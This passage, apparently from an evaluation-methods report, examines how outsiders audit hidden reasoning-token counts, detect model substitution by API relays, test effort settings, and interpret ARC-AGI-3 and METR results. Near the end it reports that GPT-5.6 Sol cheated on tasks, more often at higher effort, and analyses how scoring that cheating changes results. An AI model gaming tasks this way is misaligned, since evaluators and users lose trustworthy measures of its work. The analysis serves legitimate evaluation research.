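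This is reasonable evidence that the two models didn't work systematically through the longer strings. However, the growth rates describe what a model needs to solve every case, and some cases have valid shortcuts. The researchers generated the ungrammatical strings by picking symbols at random, so a model could reject some of them quickly and correctly. Also, while a token count that grows too slowly suggests that the model skipped necessary work, one that grows at the right rate could still include a lot of wasted text.

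These models are now old, and *GIM* found in 2026 that token use kept rising up to the hardest questions. Petty and colleagues didn't vary the effort setting, although their task would suit that experiment. If high effort moved the peak to longer strings, the setting would be helping the model keep working on harder cases. If it added the same number of tokens to every string, the extra text would probably be of little use.

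### Audits of the count itself

All of these methods except response time depend on the provider's token count being correct. The provider produces the count and earns more when it is higher, so researchers have looked for ways to audit it.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that keeps the reasoning hidden. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and calculates a numerical fingerprint of each token and its block, with software the auditor chooses. It then computes a short code, called a hash, from each fingerprint, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and sends that final hash to the auditor. Changing any fingerprint would change the final hash, so the provider can't alter the fingerprints afterwards without detection. When a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a random sample of fingerprints and checks that they lead to the same final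 hash.

This shows that the provider committed to a list of the stated length, but the list could contain filler. CoIn also uses two small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. In tests, the full method detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses, but when only 10% of the tokens were forged, it detected 40.1%. If audits were independent, five at that rate would have about a 92% chance of catching a provider that inflates its counts at least once, but repeated audits would also produce more false alarms against honest providers.

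The tests used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and the researchers added the false tokens to it themselves. For CoIn to work on a closed model, the provider would have to build the fingerprints and answer the auditor's requests, and both sides would have to trust the auditor.

The same group's second method, PALACE, needs less cooperation at the time of the audit. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the final answer. The auditor flags a reported count that is too far from the prediction. In the example the paper highlights, 63.81% of predictions were within 33% of the true number. Simpler methods did worse, and the two-layer neural networks in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* were right less than half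 the time on every dataset.

PALACE needs the provider to supply genuine examples of prompts, hidden reasoning and answers for training, and the tests again used reasoning from DeepSeek models. Variation between runs also limits its accuracy in a way that better training can't fix. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens for the same query varied by up to 9.7 times. If the answers read much the same each time, the auditor can't tell from them which run used the most reasoning. To compare effort levels, the auditor would also need training examples from each level.

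*Token Inflation*, a May 2026 reply by Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, tested whether a dishonest provider could pass these audits. It also examined a third method, a statistical auditor for services that show the customer the full reasoning. Even when the full reasoning is visible, token counts can be uncertain because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

| Audit | What the audit checks | Average overstatement that escaped detection |
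|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the submitted reasoning fits the answer | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to the predicted length | 247% |
| Statistical auditor | Whether the reported counts are consistent overall | 50.85% |

An overstatement of 1,469% would turn an honest $100 bill for reasoning into one of about $1,569. This is the highest of eight results against CoIn, and the lowest was about 537%. The experiment also used short reasoning, mostly 512 to 1,792 tokens, and the researchers found that shorter reasoning generally allowed greater relative overstatement. The figure may therefore be much lower for a high-effort response of 40,000 tokens. The PALACE result depends on the auditor trusting training data from the provider.

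The overstatement worked in each case because the auditor checks something that normally goes along with an honest count, and the provider controls the evidence for it. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence from outside the provider's control. This could come from hardware with a protected area that signs a record of what it ran, a mathematical proof that the computation took place, or a third party that runs the request again. With a closed model, the third party could do this only if the provider gave it access to the weights.

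These studies show what a dishonest provider could do. None audited a commercial service, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other provider overcharges. Even a correct token count wouldn't show that the tokens came from the model the customer asked for. Checking that requires separate tests.

Overstated token counts would also affect evaluators and customers differently. Suppose a model truly averages 2,000 tokens at low effort and 10,000 at high effort. If the provider overstated both counts by 50%, every customer would pay too much, but an evaluator would still correctly find that high effort used five times as many tokens. If the provider overstated only the high-effort count by 50%, the evaluator would find that it used 7.5 times as many.

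## Tests of which model is answering

Any comparison of effort levels assumes that the same model answered throughout. Providers have sometimes changed the model, but outsiders can test for this statistically. They send the same questions many times to the service and to a reference they trust, then check whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

Most of this research concerns relays, companies that resell access to other providers' models, often at a discount or in countries the provider doesn't serve. A relay can substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 relays in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the relays, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers resembled the advertised model's. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored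 about 84% through Google and about 37% through the relays.

The same statistics apply when an evaluator sends requests directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, with no reseller in between. But the evaluator can't use the official service as a reference, as an auditor of a relay can, because that service is what they are testing.

### Why small changes are hard to detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues set out the problem in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025). They worked with open-weight models, so they could run both the advertised model and a substitute. One substitute was a quantized version, which has the same weights at lower numerical precision.

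Asking the models what they were didn't help, because they gave at most a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often misled the check. Classifiers trained on writing style had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work, but on quantized versions they were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Comparing outputs for exact matches also failed. Over 100 prompts, commercial services never exactly matched the researchers' own copy of the model, even with random sampling turned off.

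Quantization hardly changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU at full precision and 77.84% when quantized. Scores from repeated runs of each version had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. The 0.33-point gap is only 1.6 times that, too small to distinguish from chance. Quantization also changes the probability of each token slightly, but so does running the genuine model on different hardware or software.

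Token probabilities, where a provider returns them, were the best software-based evidence of which model was answering. But they varied between machines, and checking them against the advertised model requires a copy of its weights.

### One test, step by step

When asked to pick a number or a colour from a list, each model picks some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the frequencies as a fingerprint in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

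The auditor first sends five such questions to a trusted reference, 1,000 times each, and stores the counts. The auditor then sends each question to the suspect service 50 times, or 250 requests in all. The null hypothesis is that both services give the same distribution of answers to all five questions. For each question, the auditor compares the counts using

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

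where the expected counts come from pooling the two services' answers. From this, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The last step combines the five p-values:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

A very small p-value produces a very large tangent, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the combined p-value is 0.05 or less, which sets the intended false-positive rate, the chance of rejecting an honest service, at about 5%. The test's power is the chance of rejecting when a different model is answering.

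Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models from ten families, substituting each model for every other, for a total of 240 substitutions. They published detailed success rates for four of the advertised models. With 50 answers per question, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for all four. One audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting a reference cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

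That success rate mostly measures the test's power, because it averages 15 substitutes and one honest service. The test could reject the honest service 8% of the time and still average 99.5%. However, the honest services' average p-values were between about 0.5 and 0.6, roughly what a sound test should produce.

### Partial substitution and altered settings

A dishonest service might send only some requests to a cheaper substitute. Miao and colleagues simulated this by mixing stored answers from two models, then estimated the share that came from the substitute. When the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The simulation gave every request the same chance of going to the substitute, but a real service could recognise the unusual test questions and send them all to the genuine model.

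A substitute model is much harder to detect when it gives only a small share of the answers. If it gives a fraction $\pi$ of them, the difference in frequencies is multiplied by $\pi$, and the number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/\pi^2$. Detecting a 20% share therefore takes about 25 times as many answers as detecting a complete substitution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares whole passages of text, token by token or character by character. With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of open-weight models. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as differing from the weights Meta had published. But when Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest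 one.

A substitute closely related to the requested model is also hard to detect. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for substitution with factual questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong. In its simulations, the test detected the substitution only 4.0% of the time when GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests meant for GPT-6 Astra, and 77.7% of the time when Luna answered half.

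An audit can also make the opposite error and reject a model that hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its prompt or sampling in 26 ways. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits. Under moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in a particular format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the large changes, but Claude and DeepSeek passed every audit under a few of them.

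A rejection therefore means that something affecting the answers differs, but it may not be the model. Accusing a relay of fraud requires more evidence. An evaluator may not need to know the cause, because a hidden change of prompt can spoil a comparison of settings as thoroughly as a change of model.

### Detecting a changed effort level

Miao and colleagues didn't test whether their method can detect a changed effort level, so the study gives no detection rate for such changes. They turned reasoning off where they could and used the lowest level elsewhere, and none of the 26 alterations changed that setting. The method might detect a changed effort level in Claude, since Anthropic writes the effort value into the prompt and small prompt changes sometimes caused a rejection. But a rejection wouldn't show whether the effort level or the model had changed.

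An evaluator also can't use fingerprints to check that "low" and "high" run on the same weights. The two levels may have different prompts, so their fingerprints can differ even if the weights are identical. The evaluator can still compare each level's fingerprint at the start of a test with its fingerprint at the end.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, test the effort level directly, using a method they call SWAP. The auditor sends each of a series of new puzzles twice, once at the level the customer pays for and once at a lower level, in random order. The null hypothesis is that the service treats both requests alike, so each is equally likely to get the better answer. If the paid level wins $s$ of the $d$ pairs that aren't ties, the evidence against the null hypothesis is

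$$E = \int_0^1 (1+f)^s (1-f)^{d-s}\, df$$

SWAP certifies the service when $E$ reaches 20. Seven wins in a row are enough, bringing $E$ to about 32. The auditor can check $E$ after every pair and stop at any point, and the chance of certifying a service that treats both levels alike still never exceeds 5%.

SWAP needs puzzles on which more effort helps, but it doesn't need an official reference. The researchers found suitable puzzles for 20 of 27 models. On GPT-6 Astra, the two effort levels succeeded or failed together. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, they gave the same result in 29 of 30 pairs. For Claude Fable 5.2, an audit would have cost more than $10.

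Six of seven commercial relays failed on at least one model. Some failures are hard to explain innocently. On one relay, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 7% at the paid level and 5% at low, compared with 94% and 6% on a channel known to forward requests unchanged. Other failures are much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90% and 70% on one relay, which SWAP classed as a downgrade, and 90% and 72% on another, which it classed as an upgrade. Both results look like a working effort setting that happened to show a smaller gap than usual.

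A pass shows only that the paid level gets better answers than the lower one, which could still be true if the service ran "high" as "medium". Zhang and colleagues expect that most such cases would run out of their allotted pairs before reaching 20, but they didn't test this on their controlled relay. An evaluator could run SWAP on a provider's own API to confirm that the setting has an effect, but not to measure how much computation it adds.

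### When the provider is the only reference

Some tests require an auditor to run a local copy of the model as a reference, which is possible when the weights are open. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that compares a service's answer with about 100 answers from a local copy, using the copy's token probabilities. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run such a test on Claude or GPT. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can instead be the same service at an earlier date.

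Suppose an evaluator asks a closed model to pick a colour 200 times on October 1 and 200 times on November 1:

| Answer | October 1 | November 1 | Expected on each date if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 120 | 90 | 105 |
| Green | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Red | 30 | 40 | 35 |

The formula gives

$$\chi^2 = 2 \times \left(\frac{15^2}{105} + \frac{10^2}{60} + \frac{5^2}{35}\right) \approx 9.05$$

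With three possible answers, the p-value is $e^{-\chi^2/2}$, or about 1.1%, which would be good evidence of a change if the evaluator had asked only this question. If the evaluator also asked four others, with p-values of 30%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the combined p-value is 5.4%, just short of a rejection. With 400 answers per date in the same proportions, the colour question's p-value would be about 0.01% and the combined one about 0.06%. The evaluator has to choose the number of answers in advance, because adding more until the test rejects would raise the false-positive rate.

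If the larger test does reject, the evaluator knows that the service answered differently on the two dates, but not why. The provider may have changed the weights, the hidden prompt, the default effort or the way its servers run the model. The evaluator also can't tell which date's version matches the published description. The November version may be faulty, or the October version may have been faulty and the provider has since fixed it. Even if the test finds no difference, the service may have departed from its description on both dates.

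Regular monitoring can at least narrow down when a change happened. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports hourly checks of the probabilities for a single output token on 189 services over more than four months. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service this way costs about $0.14 a year. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI services. Their detection threshold was high, so they could have missed smaller changes. They asked several providers about suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Nebius, a hosting company, said only that it makes changes regularly.

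This method works only if the provider returns token probabilities, which Anthropic didn't do when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. It also uses only the first token, so it could miss a change in how long a model reasons.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need the API to return probabilities. The test uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, with the temperature set close to 0. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so at a low temperature a tiny change in the scores has a large effect on the probabilities. If the scores of two tied tokens move apart by 0.02, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1. Chauvin and colleagues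 tried the method on 131 services and found usable prompts for most. The method isn't suitable for models such as Claude Sonnet 5, whose API rejects any temperature setting.

Repeating a test also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise an average of between two and three a year on a service that never changed. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven gained or lost a warning. They collected fresh official answers each time, which helps separate changes at the relay from changes at the provider. But they didn't run the same retest on the official service alone, so it isn't clear how many of the seven were due to chance.

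### What secure hardware could prove

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a report of the software it loaded. That software checks a hash of the model's weights, and the hash would change if the weights did. A customer can verify the signature before sending a request.

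Anyone can calculate the correct hash for an open-weight model and compare. A closed model's weights stay private, but the customer can check whether the same model name always comes with the same hash. This would show whether the same weights were used throughout a test, so it would reveal a switch to weights stored at lower precision. It wouldn't show that the weights are the ones the provider described, because no outsider knows what their hash should be.

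The design requires the provider to publish the program that runs the model. If that program also turned the "high" setting into an instruction, an evaluator could read how it did so, which testing the model's answers cannot reveal. The slowdown seems tolerable. On a small Llama model, the secure version handled about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and about 15% fewer with one. The larger obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer the secure version, and customers have to trust the chip's maker.

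## How evaluation groups choose and report settings

Some of the choices evaluators make in running and scoring a test can matter more than the effort level. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In each game, the model sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it, so the model loses no points for thinking between actions, however long it takes.

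*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, reports that people can solve every game. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. OpenAI found this score puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics, and it looked at how the harness handled the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth of the earlier number.

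The first setting keeps the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every action, so on the next turn the model saw its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. In an invented example, a model needs 2,000 tokens to work out how a game behaves, and then 300 per move to apply what it knows. 100 moves take 200,000 tokens if it has to start again each time, but 2,000 + 99 × 300 = 31,700 if it remembers, which is also about a sixth. A model that keeps its reasoning can write much less and play better.

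The second setting is compaction, which summarises long histories and is also used in Codex. Without it, the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol also gradually lost its record of early moves.

OpenAI gave figures only for the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. It also ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the 25 public games count equally, a gain of 25 points is equivalent to fully solving about six games. That is probably too large to be luck, and ARC Prize later also found a large gain with a newer OpenAI model.

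The drop in output tokens probably overstates the saving in computation, because retained reasoning becomes input that the model has to process in later requests. When ARC Prize compared the two approaches on the newer model, total tokens fell by 49% on the games that both solved.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score comes from the public games, while Opus 5's is apparently from the semi-private games, since ARC Prize lists it alongside Sol's semi-private score of 7.8%. Neither score can be safely converted into the other. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games, yet Sol did worse on them.

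### The case for a generic harness

ARC Prize chose a plain harness because, as The Decoder reported at the benchmark's launch, it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build software around it. A hand-crafted harness contains part of the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played through such a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

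In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness built for the benchmark. Models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game, and planned with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, but that score combines results from two effort levels. Sol played every game at xhigh, then replayed at max the games where it had scored below 80, and the researchers kept the better result for each.

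Keeping the better of two attempts raises a model's score even if the model plays no better. Suppose a model scores 90 or 50 on a game with equal probability, so its average is 70. If it replays the game after every 50 and keeps the higher score, it ends with 90 three times out of four, and its average rises to 80. Someone who compared that average with another model's single attempt would credit the harness or the higher effort level with 10 points that came from the second attempt.

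Unlike a harness made for the benchmark, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3, and any API customer can use them. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out such harnesses in his reply but considered general API settings fair. He acknowledged that providers would then use different settings, and thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

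OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on evaluations that use its settings, because those settings match the ones in ChatGPT and Codex. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a model to use in those products, but it is less convincing as a general rule because it lets each provider choose the conditions of its own test.

### Two harnesses and two rankings

ARC Prize now reports two scores, each from a different harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model writes its own visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard score compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider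 designed for it.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on November 17, 2026. That is the adapter score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, along with standard scores for two competitors:

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's results list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
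| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Faisal confirms that the listed scores for Astra and Argon come from adapters. Fable's presumably does too, since it is far above the standard score. Fable leads by 11 points on the standard harness, while Astra leads by about 2 in the listed scores. The 100% is more relevant to someone building an agent on OpenAI's API, because they can turn on the same features. The standard scores are more useful for comparing how well the models manage their own notes under identical conditions.

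But identical conditions affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes this reasoning removes information they have learned to rely on. Argon's listed score is 48 points above its standard score, compared with about 30 for Astra and 17 for Fable. Part of the standard ranking may reflect how closely each provider's training conditions match ARC Prize's interface.

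The adapter has a different drawback for anyone trying to measure compute. On the standard harness, an evaluator can read the notes passed from one turn to the next. With the adapter, outsiders can't read the retained reasoning, and the provider's service does the summarising, so the evaluator can't inspect that part of the harness. If the provider later improved the summaries, the score could rise with no change to the model or its effort level.

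People also mix up the two kinds of score. ARC Prize's results list has GPT-6.2's 100.00% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column, with no text in the table to indicate that the harnesses differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the same confusion over GPT-6 Astra in September, when many reports, including TNW's own, compared its 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness.

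On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 62 points, from 7.8% to 70.3%, assuming that ARC Prize didn't change the harness in between. That is a very large gain in four months. The other 30 points of the apparent gain appear only when Astra is run with the adapter. The adapter's effect depends on the model, so those 30 points don't measure its effect in general.

### One effort setting in two harnesses

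ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in both harnesses, on the semi-private games:

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
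| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to max adds 45.2 points to Astra's score on the standard harness but only 0.6 on the adapter. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would report that effort matters enormously for Astra on these games, while one who used only the adapter would report that it hardly matters. The adapter keeps Astra's memory intact, and Astra then does so well at every effort level that it has almost no room to improve. The standard harness discards its reasoning, so Astra has to work the game out repeatedly, and more thinking per turn helps with that.

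The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best result from each column, so it changes the effort level as well as the harness. The first score is from max effort and the second from high. The adapter adds 45.1 points when both are at high and 35.9 when both are at max. Choosing the best of six runs also favours lucky runs. The adapter's scores differ by only 3.2 points across all six effort levels, and with one run at each level, there is no good reason to think that high is better than max.

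On the adapter, every increase in effort made the run cheaper, and "max" cost 26% less than "none". "Max" was also the cheapest level on the standard harness. This is probably because a model that thinks more before it acts needs fewer actions, and so makes fewer requests that process the history again. ARC Prize's post doesn't break down token counts by level, so readers can't use it to check this explanation.

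This makes a common kind of chart misleading. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects the points for each model's reasoning levels with a line, which it describes as showing how more reasoning time affects performance. On such a chart, Astra's line for the standard harness would run mostly backwards, with the highest effort at the low-cost end. A reader who used cost as a proxy for reasoning would conclude that Astra scores lower the more it reasons.

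The "none" row is puzzling because, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra returns an error for that value. ARC Prize may have had access to a version that accepted it, or may have left the setting out, in which case Astra would have run at its default level. On the standard harness, the row is close to medium in both score and cost, but on the adapter it cost 22% more than medium, so it's unclear which explanation is right. If "none" did mean the default, that would help explain why Astra apparently did twice as well without reasoning as at low effort.

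TNW uses this row for its strongest point, that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beats Astra at max on the standard harness by 34 points. The argument holds without this row, since the low row gives a gap of 35 points. A column showing the value the service applied, next to the value ARC Prize requested, would have removed the doubt.

### What ARC Prize's rules cover

ARC Prize publishes an unusually specific testing policy. It creates a configuration file for each model with the name, reasoning levels and token limits, and it releases its testing software. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays of the games. It calculates costs from public prices, so they are comparable with what a customer would pay, but they are weak evidence of how much computation the provider used.

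Two of the rules affect effort comparisons. When ARC Prize can't complete a level because requests time out, which happens more often at higher effort, it leaves the level out and promises to say so and explain why. This is much better than silently discarding the requests that timed out. For runs that don't produce full output, the leaderboard counts the remaining tasks as wrong, so readers need the number of unfinished tasks to tell whether a low score at high effort reflects unfinished work.

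Under the policy, ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average. The likely reason is cost, since the 12 Astra runs cost about $358,500 together and repeating just one would have cost at least another $17,000. But without repeated runs, nobody can use the published totals to calculate a margin of error for the differences between neighbouring levels.

The same policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000. All 12 Astra runs exceeded that, and the most expensive cost five times the cap. ARC Prize presumably made an exception for an important model. But if the cap applies to only some models, a model with a low score might have done better with more money, so ARC Prize should report the exception next to the results.

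### What privileged access adds

Some evaluators get more access than ordinary customers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for a report published on June 26. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read Sol's raw reasoning, and it received a guide to setting up the Codex harness, along with answers to a questionnaire about risk.

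From the raw reasoning, METR could see things that a usage record doesn't show, such as whether a long answer contained a derivation or a loop, and whether the model gave up and guessed. An evaluator with this access can also count the reasoning tokens independently, if the text is complete and the tokenizer is available. The setup guide makes the kind of mismatch that OpenAI complained about on ARC-AGI-3 less likely. Comparing the two versions could show whether refusals, or a safeguard that interrupts the model, were lowering a score.

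METR still reached the model through an API. Nothing in the list of what it received would let it check the number of active parameters, the numerical precision or whether the service ran several attempts at once. It also had to take OpenAI's word that the version it tested was the one customers would get. Even with this access, an evaluator can't tell how much compute an effort setting uses.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top. The approved post still includes an awkward finding, that the main measurement depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. Readers can't tell whether anything was removed during the review.

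Even with better access, evaluators still have to decide how to score cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports that Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of about 24, and the higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

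The rule for scoring cheating can create or remove an effect of effort on the score. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks without cheating at low effort and 52% at high effort, and cheats successfully on another 5% at low effort and 20% at high effort. Its score rises from 55% to 72% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, but only from 50% to 52% if the evaluator counts it as failure. This pattern is realistic for Sol, which looked up the fix far more often at higher effort in the software tests by Sun and colleagues. Evaluators who compare effort levels should therefore publish both totals.

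### Allowances and actual use

Evaluators can also avoid relying on effort labels by reporting a budget. The October 2026 paper *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* states what information the model receives, which harness it runs in and the maximum number of tokens it may use. It reports the tokens actually used separately.

The evaluator sets the token allowance, and someone else can set it again, whereas actual use is a result that depends on the model, the tasks and the effort level. If a model may write 100,000 tokens and stops after 6,000, it is wrong to describe the test as "with 100,000 tokens of compute". Reporting only the 6,000 is also incomplete, because the model might have written more on a harder task and the reader wouldn't know whether the allowance permitted that.

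An evaluator can also set the allowance in money. With a limit of $20,000 per run, only four of ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs would have finished, all of them using the adapter at medium effort or above. The published totals don't show what the other eight would have scored if stopped at that limit. To find out, an evaluator has to log when each task was completed.

With such a log, an evaluator can use one set of runs to compute scores for many smaller budgets. For a budget of 8,000 tokens, the evaluator counts a correct answer only if the model finished within 8,000 tokens. This works when the limit isn't shown to the model, as with an ordinary token cap that only cuts off the output. If the budget is shown, the method fails because a smaller budget may change how the model plans its answer.

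### A worked report

In this hypothetical comparison, an evaluator uses only data an outsider could collect to test how the effort setting affects Model X's results on 200 mathematics problems. The evaluator sends each problem to the API three times at low effort, three times at high effort, and three more times at high effort under a separate label, for 1,800 calls. Comparing the two high-effort sets shows how much results vary when the setting stays the same.

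Before starting, the evaluator saves the provider's documentation and decides to count unfinished answers as wrong. The evaluator then sends the calls directly to the provider in random order from November 9 to 13, 2026. Each call starts a new conversation with no tools and has a cap of 32,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning. All 1,800 responses include the same dated model name.

| | Low | High | High, second set |
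|---|---|---|---|
| Effort requested | low | high | high |
| Effort stated in the responses | low in all 600 | high in all 600 | high in all 600 |
| Median output tokens | 1,900 | 7,800 | 7,700 |
| Mean output tokens | 3,100 | 11,400 | 11,600 |
| 90th percentile of output tokens | 7,100 | 29,500 | 30,100 |
| Answers cut off at the cap | 6 | 48 | 51 |
| Correct answers | 384 (64.0%) | 420 (70.0%) | 414 (69.0%) |

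The second row should come from the responses. If the provider doesn't return the value, the entry should be "not reported", even when the documentation makes the answer seem obvious. Below the table, the evaluator lists what remains unknown in this example: the number of active parameters, the precision, any parallel attempts and whether both levels run on the same weights.

High effort scored 6.0 points more than low. To get a margin of error, the evaluator calculates the difference for each problem and finds a standard deviation of 32 points across the 200. The 95% interval is then

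$$6.0 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{32}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 6.0 \pm 4.4$$

or 1.6 to 10.4 points. Between the two sets at high effort, the difference is −1.0 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +2.9. So the effect of the setting is distinguishable from zero, and the repeat gives no sign of a fault in the procedure. The size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

The cap cut off 8% of answers at high effort and 1% at low. Without it, the gap would have been 14 points (78 − 64) if every unfinished answer at high effort had been right and every one at low effort wrong, and 5 points (70 − 65) in the opposite case. These limits don't include random error, but they show that the cap probably reduced the measured benefit of high effort and can't have created it.

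Model X scored higher at high effort with a cap of 32,000 tokens, but a cap of 8,000 would have reversed the result. In the evaluator's log, it gave 360 correct answers within 8,000 tokens at low effort and 258 at high effort, so the scores would have been 60% and 43%. Because the better setting depends on the cap, the report has to state the cap in the same place as the score.

A typical abstract might describe these data as follows:

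> Giving Model X 3.7 times as much compute improved its mathematical reasoning by six points.

The 3.7 is the ratio of mean output tokens, so "compute" claims too much. "Mathematical reasoning" goes beyond 200 problems of one kind, and the sentence has no interval, date or cap. The data support this instead:

> On these 200 problems, from November 9 to 13, 2026, Model X answered 70.0% of requests correctly at high effort and 64.0% at low, a difference of 6.0 points (95% interval: 1.6 to 10.4). The cap of 32,000 output tokens cut off 8% of answers at high and 1% at low. The provider reported 3.7 times as many output tokens at high effort; we could not measure the computation.
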